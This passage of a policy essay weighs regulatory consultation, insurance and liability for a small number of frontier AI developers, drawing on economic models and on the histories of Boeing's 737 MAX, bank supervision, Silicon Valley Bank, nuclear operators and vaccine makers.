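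No rival could undercut a single insurer by asking fewer questions. In a mutual, each developer would also have money at stake in the others' safety. But developers might be reluctant to share technical secrets with an insurer their competitors partly own, and might prefer low premiums to strict conditions.

No insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss, either. An insurer whose policy paid at most $20 billion would have a strong reason to make a catastrophe less likely, but no reason to care whether the damage was $20 billion or $10 trillion. It might put too much effort into preventing moderate disasters, which are more common, and too little into preventing the rare ones that matter most.

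Insurers would also have little past experience to base premiums on. Texas insurers could look at a driller's record and at thousands of other wells. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and a developer's lack of accidents so far is weak evidence of how safe a new and more capable model will be. Weil expects insurers to depend on better methods for testing models. Before release, an insurer of Larch would have to read its safety plans and try to get past its filter, much as officials do in consultation, but the insurer could also raise the premium or refuse to insure the model.

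## What should change in principle when there are only a few firms?

Having only a few large firms strengthens the case for consultation, mainly because officials can get to know each firm and deal with it often. But it also makes regulatory capture easier and leaves officials more dependent on what the firms tell them, so consultation needs to be backed by a sanction the government would use. For liability, a small industry makes it easier to work out who caused a harm, but gives courts few cases to learn from. These conclusions come from theory and simple models, and can be tested against the histories of Boeing and the large banks.

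### A separate standard for each company

In Shavell's example, replacing the single standard with a separate one for each firm would save about $1.50 per firm. Finding out how much harm each firm could cause is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than that per firm.

This might seem to favour consultation when firms are few, but the number of firms makes no difference to the result. Shavell doesn't work out the general case, though it follows from his formula. If spending k dollars on care cuts the chance of an accident by about 63 per cent, the saving per firm is:

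k × (ln of the average harm − average of ln harm)

In his example, k is $10 and the part in brackets is about 0.151, so the saving is about $1.51 whether there are 5 firms or 5,000. It also stays the same if every firm could cause ten times as much harm, because officials would raise every standard by the same amount.

The saving depends on how much firms differ. If officials already knew that every firm could cause between $50,000 and $60,000 of harm, separate standards would save less than 2 cents per firm. Frontier developers build similar products, so officials might gain little by setting separate standards for them.

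The saving also grows with the cost of care. If k were $10 million instead of $10, the saving would be about $1.5 million per firm, which would pay for a lot of investigation. So the size of frontier developers, rather than their small number, favours consultation here.

Having few firms is a disadvantage if officials need expertise that costs the same however many firms they supervise. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. A hundred such engineers would cost $100 million a year, or $20 million for each of five developers. By Shavell's formula, that $20 million is worth paying only if a developer would have to spend more than about $133 million a year on care to cut its risk by 63 per cent. With 15 developers, the threshold would be about $44 million.

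Such sums are plausible for the largest companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests regulating companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Officials also need the power to impose the standards they choose. They can learn from consultation how dangerous Larch's model is, but in Shavell's example the saving comes from a binding rule.

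### Dealing with the same company again and again

A company that will meet the same officials next year has a reason to stay on good terms with them. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) uses game theory to work out when that reason is strong enough for the company to cooperate.

Scholz starts with two air pollution cases in California. In one, a company and its local agency agreed on a production change that cut emissions by more than the legally required equipment would have, and cost less. In the other, after years of legal battles, the company installed the required equipment and ran it as little as it could. Scholz puts rough figures on these cases and adds two hypothetical outcomes. The table gives the annual pollution cut and cost to the company.

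| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If the two sides met only once, then whatever the other side did, evading would save the company $1 million and strict enforcement would cut another 25 tons. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because they would end up with 75 tons cut at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons and $2 million.

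If the agency and a company meet repeatedly, the agency can play tit for tat by being flexible if the company complied last time and strict if it didn't. A company that evades saves $1 million now. To get back on good terms, it then has to comply while the agency is strict, which costs $4 million instead of $2 million. Evading pays only if the company values money in the next round less than half as much as money now.

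Scholz calls this value w. It combines the usual discount for later money with the chance that there will be another round. Cooperation lasts if:

w > the larger of (t − r)/(r − s) and (p − s)/(t − p)

Here t and r are the company's payoffs from evading and complying when the agency is flexible, and p and s are the corresponding payoffs when the agency is strict. The second fraction matters for a company that has already evaded and is deciding whether to start complying. With payoffs of −1, −2, −3 and −4, both fractions equal 0.5. Scholz puts w at about 0.8 for an average industrial company, so such a company should cooperate.

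Having few firms helps because officials can return to each one sooner. If w is 0.8 for yearly meetings, it is about 0.51 for meetings every three years, which is barely enough, and 0.11 for meetings every ten years. An agency with thousands of workplaces to cover may take ten years to return to one of them, but a regulator of five developers could meet each one every month.

The company also has to expect to keep dealing with the regulator. Suppose Larch saw a 40 per cent chance that, before the next meeting, Congress would abolish the regulator or a rival would put Larch out of business. Its w would fall from 0.8 to 0.48, and Larch would do better by evading. A bigger immediate reward for evading also makes compliance less likely. If evading a flexible agency cost Larch only $200,000 instead of $1 million, w would have to exceed 0.9 for Larch to comply. Developers racing to release a model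 first may face that kind of temptation.

In another of Scholz's examples, cooperation requires a w of at least 0.67. If officials let cooperative companies use methods that cost 10 per cent less, the requirement drops to 0.23. This favours consultation, since officials have to understand a company's methods before they can accept a cheaper one.

But closer supervision can backfire. If officials get better at finding problems in cooperative companies but not in evasive ones, the required w rises from 0.67 to 0.92. Larch might decide that sharing its test results would mainly lead officials to make it fix more faults.

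Advice alone doesn't produce cooperation in this model. If the agency were always flexible, the company would save $1 million by evading every time. That fits leading developers' retreat from their own safety commitments. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, points out that no outside standard prevented this retreat, though that doesn't prove a penalty would have prevented it.

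### A pyramid of sanctions

In 1992 the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite developed this idea into a pyramid of increasingly severe sanctions. Officials start at the bottom with persuasion. If the company doesn't respond, they move up to a warning, then a fine, then criminal charges, and finally the suspension or loss of its licence. If it starts to comply, they move back down. Ayres and Braithwaite expected most regulation to happen through persuasion, because companies would know that harsher sanctions would follow if they didn't comply.

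The steps in the middle matter because an agency whose only penalty is closing a company can't credibly threaten to do that over a late report. In Larch's case, officials might first ask for a second layer of screening, then order more tests, then fine the company, and stop the release only if those steps failed.

The threat at the top of the pyramid, shutting a firm down, is less credible when there are only a few firms. If hospitals and the armed forces use Larch's model, shutting Larch down would hurt the government too and leave even fewer competitors. Larch would know this. In Scholz's pollution example, a company with a w of 0.8 complies only if it sees more than about a 63 per cent chance that the agency will carry out its threat.

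Governments sometimes use severe sanctions against important developers. Thomas reports that the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and that the government lifted them after informal negotiations. So the threat to stop a release can be credible, at least for a while.

A penalty is less useful if companies don't know how to avoid it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* objects that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases based on criteria it hasn't specified. Tit for tat works partly because a company can easily see what will trigger a penalty and what will end it. Thomas would add lighter sanctions, such as extra tests for a borderline model and closer monitoring of repeat offenders, and reserve suspensions and large fines for major violations.

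Failing to punish one company can also affect how the rest behave. Scholz cites Chester Bowles, who drew on his time in the American price control office during the Second World War. Bowles thought about 20 per cent of firms would always comply, 5 per cent never would, and the other 75 per cent would comply only if they believed officials would punish the 5 per cent. Among five developers, one persistent offender would be a fifth of the industry. If it was also the developer the government relied on most, officials might let it off, and the others would notice and might stop complying too.

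### Capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation that serves their own interests. Mancur Olson had explained in 1965 why small groups organise more easily than large ones.

Suppose a weaker testing rule would save developers $100 million in total and cost 100 million people $2 each. With five developers, each would save $20 million and could easily justify hiring lobbyists. With 5,000, each would save only $20,000 and might leave the lobbying to others. Few people would fight the rule to save $2, so it could pass even though it would cost the public twice what it saved the industry.

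Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that regulatory capture often grows out of ordinary contact, without any corruption, because officials in technical fields find it hard not to defer to the firms' expertise. The frequent meetings that help sustain cooperation also create this risk.

Ball adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. He also worries that other groups, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers, could press an AI regulator to protect their jobs from automation.

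The developers are also rivals, which may limit how far they cooperate against a regulator. Thomas argues that any rule will cost some of them more than others, so at least one will usually benefit from its enforcement. But all of them would benefit from a rule that kept new competitors out or made safety testing cheaper.

Thomas proposes an industry-funded body, supervised by the government, that would write and enforce the rules. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three. He takes the idea from FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. As another safeguard, Ayres and Braithwaite suggested giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat in the negotiations.

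The risk of capture is an argument for liability. Judges hear many kinds of cases and jurors usually serve for only one, so a developer has little chance to build a relationship with them. A developer can still lobby legislators to limit what victims can claim, as the makers of small aircraft did before Congress ended their liability for old planes.

### Learning from so few companies

Regulators rely on companies for information, and Cary Coglianese, Richard Zeckhauser and Edward Parson argued in 2004 that companies can exploit this by choosing what to reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the public to depend on large AI developers to learn about the risks for the foreseeable future, even with strong regulation and many more independent testers. They also warn that if legal duties applied only once a model showed a dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to look for one.

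Regulators can learn some things without consulting developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators can identify the companies training the largest models by tracking their chip and energy use, and can roughly predict how capable those models will be. This works less well as developers find ways to improve their models besides training larger ones.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that governments without technical expertise struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements, but that if they leave this to the industry, companies make choices about values that should belong to the public. Hadfield and Clark, who works at Anthropic, would make companies buy oversight from competing private regulators licensed by the government. With only five developers, though, a private regulator might have just one or two clients and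 be afraid of losing them.

Officials also have few companies to compare. The Ohio study could match thousands of advised employers with similar unadvised ones, which nobody could do with five developers. Chance could mislead a regulator too. If five equally careful developers each averaged one serious incident a year, the chance that at least one of them had three or more in a given year would be about one in three. Officials would have to study how each incident happened, which requires the access that consultation can provide.

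### Suing a few large companies

If the clinics knew that a criminal had used a frontier model to attack them, they would have only a handful of developers to investigate. Conversely, Curl and Rozenshtein argue that spreading AI development more widely may make the law harder to enforce.

Victims may not need to identify which developer's model harmed them. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women harmed by the drug DES sue several of its makers without proving which company made the pills their mothers had taken. Each maker could owe damages in proportion to its market share. But the makers all sold the same drug, and courts might not extend this rule to AI models, which differ from one another.

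Easier identification helps only if victims realise that AI was involved. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that they find out, a 50 per cent chance that they then identify the model, and a 50 per cent chance that they then sue and win. On average, the developer pays for 5 per cent of the harm it causes. If victims could always identify the model, the figure would rise to only 10 per cent.

A small industry also produces few court rulings. Suppose each of five developers faces a serious claim every two years and 90 per cent of claims settle, a share Shavell uses in one of his examples. Courts would decide one case every four years, and by then nobody would still be using the model involved. Insurers would have two or three claims a year to learn from. With 5,000 firms facing claims at the same rate, courts would decide 250 cases a year.

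The developer also has more at stake than the person suing it. If Larch expects 50 similar claims of $2 million each, losing the first could cost it $100 million, so it may spend far more on lawyers than a victim could. The legal scholar Marc Galanter explained in 1974 that such defendants can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight those likely to produce a favourable ruling. The few rulings courts make may therefore favour developers. This is less of a problem when a state or a large insurer brings the case, as in Minnesota's suit against the tobacco companies.

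### Regulating the whole company

Most proposals for regulating frontier AI apply to models above a threshold, usually set by the computing power used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies instead, and the case for this is stronger when only a few companies are at the frontier.

One reason to base rules on a company's spending rather than on individual models is that models change quickly. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, was better at coding and mathematics than many larger ones, but it almost certainly fell below the computing threshold in California's SB 1047. It is also hard to say when a developer has made a new model, since developers can keep changing an existing model or combine several. A company's spending changes more slowly and is easier for officials to follow.

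Another reason is that some risks don't come from any single model. Larch might fail to notice that an employee was sabotaging its security, or use an unreleased model carelessly inside the company. It might also have a powerful model that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker one that has it. Officials who assessed each model separately could miss the danger of using them together.

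Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with the way governments regulate banks. Officials watch the bank itself because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They can assess a drug as a product, since it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Under a system like the one for banks, Larch might have to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found, and also before any decision that could greatly increase the risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say how strict the rules should be, but they mention options from simple disclosure to the constant inspection of nuclear plants.

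*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the case for a computing threshold. Computing power is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and it has been closely related to what similar models can do. A high threshold also automatically exempts small developers. Governments can also use both computing power and revenue to decide which companies have the most duties, as California and New York do.

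A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few developers, an attempt would be obvious. They are more worried about dangerous abilities spreading to companies well behind the frontier. Rules for the largest developers wouldn't cover those companies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this problem.

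If regulation covers the whole company, standing supervision has an advantage, because officials can't learn how a company handles its secrets or its staff by testing a finished model. Liability also covers the whole company, in that Larch can be liable for a careless employee as well as a faulty filter, but it applies only after harm has occurred.

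## What happened in industries with only a few firms?

In aircraft making, banking, nuclear power and vaccines, close contact with a regulator seems to have helped mainly when officials learned about a problem and then made the firm fix it. Boeing kept officials from understanding a dangerous piece of software. Bank supervisors saw much of what was wrong at Silicon Valley Bank but didn't force it to act. American nuclear operators did better, partly because they policed one another. Lawsuits won money for victims and made documents public, but usually after the disaster. In the 1980s, lawsuits also nearly left the United States without a whooping cough vaccine.

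### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A new airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that it meets safety rules. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check everything, so it lets some of the manufacturer's own employees make decisions on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do all the delegated work itself.

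Delegation gives a regulator expertise it couldn't otherwise afford, but the representatives answer to both the regulator and the company. The FAA used to appoint many of these engineers itself and deal with them directly. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed them. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the FAA certified the first MAX in March 2017 as the twelfth variation on the 737, so Boeing needed approval for the changes, not for a whole new plane. One change was MCAS, software that relied on a single sensor at a time and automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing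 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

The FAA had known about MCAS, but it had not known enough about it. Late in the design, Boeing changed the software so that it could act at lower speeds and move the tail much further. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA unit responsible for pilot training about this change. The unit agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals, so most pilots had never heard of it.

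The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic majority published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the authorised representatives knew about the result, but Boeing didn't tell the FAA. An international panel of aviation regulators had concluded in 2019 that Boeing's information about MCAS was too fragmented for the FAA to assess the system properly.

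Officials also failed to act on what they did know. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency warned pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash happened three months after that analysis.

### What Boeing paid, and the door plug

Boeing's largest cost came from regulators, who grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States. The grounding directly cost Boeing roughly $20 billion.

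In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. It agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion went to airlines, $500 million to the families of those who died, and $243.6 million to the government as a penalty, which was about 1 per cent of the cost of the grounding. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance programme. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged, one of the two pilots.

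Boeing also faced lawsuits from the victims' families. In a 2021 deal, it accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian crash, and the families gave up their claims for punitive damages. Boeing settled most of the suits over the two crashes before trial. The first jury to decide one awarded $28.45 million to a victim's family in November 2025.

Shareholders sued the directors too. Their lawyers obtained internal records, and the judge who let the case go ahead noted that the board had had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety expertise and create an office where employees could raise concerns. This is the clearest case of a lawsuit changing how Boeing was run, although the directors paid nothing.

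On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with prosecutors ended, a panel filling an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to repair rivets and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place, and nobody had recorded the removal. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. It also criticised the FAA for not dealing with Boeing's repeated failures to document such work.

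The payments didn't make Boeing careful enough to prevent another serious failure. In May 2024 prosecutors concluded that the company had broken the agreement by not building an adequate compliance programme. But the door plug failure is an imperfect test of whether the payments worked, because the 2021 case was about deceiving the FAA over software and the 2024 failure was a factory mistake. Boeing did correct MCAS, which now compares two sensors. The FAA required this fix before letting the plane fly again, so the regulator's power to keep it grounded probably mattered more than the lawsuits.

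Congress and the FAA have since relied less on Boeing's own checks. A 2020 law gave the FAA a say in who becomes an authorised representative. After the door-plug failure, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 planes a month and sent more inspectors to the factories. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 after deciding that Boeing had improved enough.

Boeing entered 2026 without a criminal conviction for either crash. It had agreed to plead guilty in 2024, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 prosecutors offered to drop the charge in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, payments to families and spending on safety, and the judge reluctantly dismissed the case that November. Families asked an appeals court to revive it. The government had good reason not to push Boeing too hard, because it buys military aircraft from the company, which is also the only American maker of large airliners.

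Larch's equivalent of the authorised representatives would be its own testers, acting for the government. They would know where the filter was weak, but Larch would decide their pay and promotions. The Boeing case suggests that the arrangement would work only if the testers were protected and could speak directly to officials.

### The supervision of large banks

Bank supervisors can rely less on the firm's staff. At large banks, government teams meet managers regularly, read internal reports and compare each bank with others. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) examines whether banks that receive more of this attention are safer.

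Supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with others would mislead. Hirtle and her co-authors, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, instead used differences between the Federal Reserve's 12 districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. Staff in each district concentrate on its largest banks. In 2014 the largest bank in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. So a $26 billion bank gets a lot of attention in St Louis but would get much less in New York.

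The researchers checked this against supervisors' confidential time records from 2006 to 2014. The top banks in each district, meaning the largest five and any others close to the fifth in size, received more than twice the supervisory hours expected for their size, complexity and financial condition. The researchers then matched these banks with similar ones in other districts that weren't among the top banks there.

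The top-ranked banks had 15 to 25 per cent fewer bad loans, as a share of their lending, than their matches. Their profits also varied less. A 20 per cent increase in supervisors' hours went with a 9 to 10 per cent fall in the volatility of earnings. That fall made a bank about as much safer as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would. The difference was larger in downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage. The closely supervised banks didn't noticeably grow more slowly or earn less.

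This study is better evidence for close contact than the trials of workplace advice, because the supervisors had a continuing relationship with each bank rather than a single meeting. But it doesn't isolate the effect of advice, because it measures the effect of more attention from officials who also have enforcement powers. A supervisor who finds a weakness can issue a confidential warning with a deadline, and if the bank ignores it, the Federal Reserve can issue a public order, fine the bank or limit its growth.

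The matching may also have missed reasons besides supervision that a bank dominating its region might take fewer risks, such as weaker competition or a more valuable business to protect. Hirtle and colleagues tried several ways of accounting for this and got similar results, but they couldn't rule it out. The very largest banks were left out because no other district had a comparable bank, so the study can't show how well supervision works on a few very large firms.

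The researchers also could not tell which of the supervisors' actions helped. They suggest that supervision gives a bank's risk managers more influence over its dealmakers, and that supervisors pass on good practice from one bank to another. Both could happen at Larch. If officials asked for the filter's test results every month, the testers who wanted a better filter would have a stronger case with their managers.

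### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 94 per cent of the deposits were uninsured, which gave customers a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

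The Federal Reserve (2023) found in its own review that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it failed, three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 of these warnings, which it calls supervisory findings, since 2019, including six in November 2021 after it examined how the bank planned for a sudden loss of deposits.

According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the November 2021 letter told the bank that its stress test made unrealistic assumptions about depositors. The test calculated whether the bank had enough ready cash to survive a crisis. The bank built a new test, which by August 2022 showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. The bank was apparently breaking a binding rule that required it to hold enough liquid assets for that period.

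The bank responded partly by changing the test's assumptions in October 2022, which cut the 30-day requirement by about $13 billion without adding any cash. In April it had similarly changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their money, which made its interest-rate risk look smaller. Supervisors knew about the October changes and planned to examine them in a review the following year, but the bank failed before they finished.

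The reviewers concluded that at each stage the supervisors could have ordered the bank to raise cash immediately, lowered its ratings sooner or imposed limits on its risk-taking. Supervisors also chose not to cite the bank for having no chief risk officer for most of 2022, because it was looking for one. The bank's profits were good, and nothing had gone wrong yet.

Federal Reserve staff told reviewers they had been cautious partly because, since about 2018, they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 they told Silicon Valley Bank to expect a formal agreement on its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it. Congress and the Federal Reserve had also raised the size at which a bank faces stricter supervision, which delayed that supervision for Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years.

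A second review, which the Federal Reserve commissioned from the consultancy Starling Advisory Group, disputes part of this explanation. Michelle Bowman, who now heads the Federal Reserve's bank supervision, announced the initial findings in September 2026, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). The review found that supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022. It attributes the delay to a long-standing fear of acting without certainty and to confusion over who could decide, and rejects the claim that the 2018 changes caused it. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the review of trying to rewrite history. She had earlier questioned Starling's links to Randal Quarles, who led supervision when those changes were made. The Federal Reserve hadn't released the full report when Bowman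 spoke, so outsiders couldn't check its reasoning.

Bowman went further in October, saying that none of the 54 warnings addressed the bank's core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 review, which lists six warnings about liquidity and one about interest-rate modelling. But the two accounts are closer than they seem. In the listed warnings, supervisors mostly told the bank to improve its methods for managing risk and never told it to hold more cash, so a bank could address every warning and remain in danger.

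Both reviews agree that officials had enough information to act much earlier. Earlier action might not have saved the bank, since a withdrawal of $40 billion in a day was unprecedented. But supervisors waited despite having the documents, the meetings and the legal powers, whereas the failure at Boeing was one of access.

Liability didn't prevent the failure either. American bank directors have long known that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which takes over failed banks, may sue them. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC sues former SVB execs over bank closure* (2025) reports that the FDIC sued 17 former executives and directors for gross negligence, almost two years after the collapse. In a separate case, a judge ruled in 2026 that officers of the bank's parent company had mismanaged its risks. ArentFox Schiff, the law firm that represented the FDIC, says the ruling lets the agency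 keep $1.71 billion that the parent's bankruptcy trust had claimed. The parent's creditors bear most of that loss, rather than the managers who made the decisions.

Managers rarely pay much. The FDIC recovered $4.38 million from directors and officers of failed banks in 2025, according to its *2025 Professional Liability Program Annual Report*. A low figure was to be expected because few banks had failed in the preceding years, but it is far smaller than the losses in a large failure. Octus, a financial news service, reports that the court in the 2026 case accepted evidence that Silicon Valley Bank had lost at least $4.52 billion on its securities.

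### Nuclear operators

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident turned much of the public against nuclear power and led the government to shut several reactors of similar design. Companies that had done nothing wrong lost money because of one operator's mistakes.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had just begun to station inspectors at nuclear plants. Most plants now have at least two of these resident inspectors, who work there every day, can enter almost any area without notice, and watch repairs and control-room staff. The NRC moves them within seven years so they don't become too loyal to the people they inspect. They give informal advice but also look for breaches, and the NRC can fine a company or close its reactor.

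The operators responded to the accident by creating a second system. Within nine months they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every American operator joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from rival companies' plants. The team watches people work, compares the plant with the best in the industry and scores it. INPO keeps its reports from the public, but the chief executives learn one another's scores at a yearly meeting. A bad score is embarrassing and can raise the premium that the operators' shared insurer charges.

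The political scientist Joseph Rees explained why this worked in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. Another serious accident anywhere could have closed the whole industry, so each operator had a reason to care about the worst plant. The Price-Anderson Act also makes operators share the cost of a large accident. They had little to lose by sharing technical knowledge, because most of them were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers.

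Peer pressure had limits, and INPO's advice had much more influence once the regulator had used its power. Rees's example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's reviewers had criticised the plant's management for years, and the company did little. In 1987 the NRC received a tip that control-room operators were sleeping on duty, and it shut the plant. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the two top executives soon left.

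Resident inspectors can miss things too, and their superiors can hesitate. In 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in reactors like the one at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and its staff drafted an order to shut that plant for inspection by the end of the year. The company asked to wait for its planned refuelling, and the NRC agreed to a delay of about six weeks. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving a steel liner about a centimetre thick. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern for the company's finances had influenced the delay. The liner held, but the NRC had made the same kind of decision as the regulators who let the MAX fly and gave Silicon Valley Bank more time.

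American plants became much more reliable. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO and the resident inspectors probably deserve some of the credit, but the NRC also wrote many new rules after 1979, and staff gained experience. Ownership also mattered. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that reactors produced about 10 per cent more power after deregulation and mergers transferred them to specialised companies. No study has been able to separate these causes, because every American operator joined INPO and had resident inspectors.

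Lawsuits played a small part. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs over Three Mile Island, and courts dismissed the main group of injury claims because the plaintiffs couldn't show that they had received enough radiation to make them ill. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion, so operators had far more financial reason to fear losing a plant than being sued by its neighbours.

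### Vaccine makers

Makers of childhood vaccines had plenty of reason to worry about lawsuits. In the early 1980s, American children received a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and the whooping cough part often caused fever and sometimes seizures. Some parents believed it had also caused permanent brain damage, and a 1982 television documentary spread that fear.

The Supreme Court later recounted in Bruesewitz v. Wyeth (2011) that people filed nine lawsuits over the vaccine between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers withdrew, and the remaining one, Lederle, estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. A dose had cost well under a dollar at the start of the decade. In 1986 Lederle charged $11.40 and said that about $8 of it was to cover lawsuits. During a shortage in 1984,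 health officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses.

Regulators already had close contact with the vaccine makers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed each vaccine and the factory that produced it, and could demand samples and test results from every batch. Officials knew about the side effects and thought the vaccine was well worth the risk, because whooping cough can kill infants. A jury could still disagree with them, and the next jury could decide differently.

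Later research has mostly failed to find that the vaccine caused permanent brain damage. In 2006, researchers tested 14 patients whose doctors had blamed the vaccine and found that 11 had a genetic mutation known to cause severe epilepsy. So the lawsuits against the makers were probably mainly over injuries the vaccine hadn't caused. The makers' withdrawal fits Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model of courts that make mistakes.

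Congress replaced most of these lawsuits with a compensation fund in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. The fund's money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. Before suing the maker, an injured person has to apply for compensation in a special federal court, which doesn't require proof that the maker did anything wrong. If the injury is on an official list and appears within a set time, the law presumes the vaccine caused it. Compensation for pain and suffering can't exceed $250,000, a limit Congress has never raised.

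People who reject the result can still sue over a manufacturing mistake or some failures to warn. In Bruesewitz, the Supreme Court decided that they can't sue on the grounds that the maker could have designed a safer vaccine. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that this would leave nobody to make companies improve their designs. The majority thought the FDA and competition from better vaccines would be enough.

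The history of the whooping cough vaccine gives the majority some support. Japan had used a version with fewer side effects since 1981, and the FDA approved one for American infants in 1996, ten years after Congress limited the lawsuits. Government-funded trials helped to show that it worked. But fear of lawsuits may have encouraged the early research, and approval was slow to come, so this history doesn't settle whether liability would have brought a safer vaccine sooner.

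The law also replaced some of the information that lawsuits would have produced. Doctors must report certain reactions after vaccination, and officials look for patterns in a national database. In 1999 these reports pointed to a rare bowel problem after a new rotavirus vaccine, and its maker withdrew it about a year after it went on sale. Without such a system, shielding vaccine makers from lawsuits would have left officials with less information about possible harms.

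The fund has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988. Prices and supplies of the older vaccines became steadier, though shortages have recurred and some makers have left the business for other reasons, including low prices.

A similar fund for AI would need something like the official list of vaccine injuries. Doctors could draw up that list because they knew when the child had received the vaccine and what the alleged reactions looked like. The clinics in Larch's case may have no such evidence. The case for sparing vaccine makers most lawsuits also depended on regulators having good evidence that the product was safe, and nobody has comparable evidence about Larch's filter.

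### Limits of the comparison with AI

Looking only at disasters makes consultation seem less effective than it is. Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank are well-known cases because they failed. When a supervisor talks a bank out of a bad idea, the warning is confidential and no harm follows, so there is no inquiry or lawsuit.

Regulator consultation may look better in the American nuclear industry than in Japan's, which also had few operators in close contact with their regulator. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable facts while following formal procedures.

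None of these histories shows what consultation or liability would do alone, because all the firms faced both lawsuits and officials who could punish them. The vaccine law comes closest to an experiment, since Congress removed most of the threat of lawsuits and kept the regulator, but it added the tax, the fund and the reporting duties at the same time.

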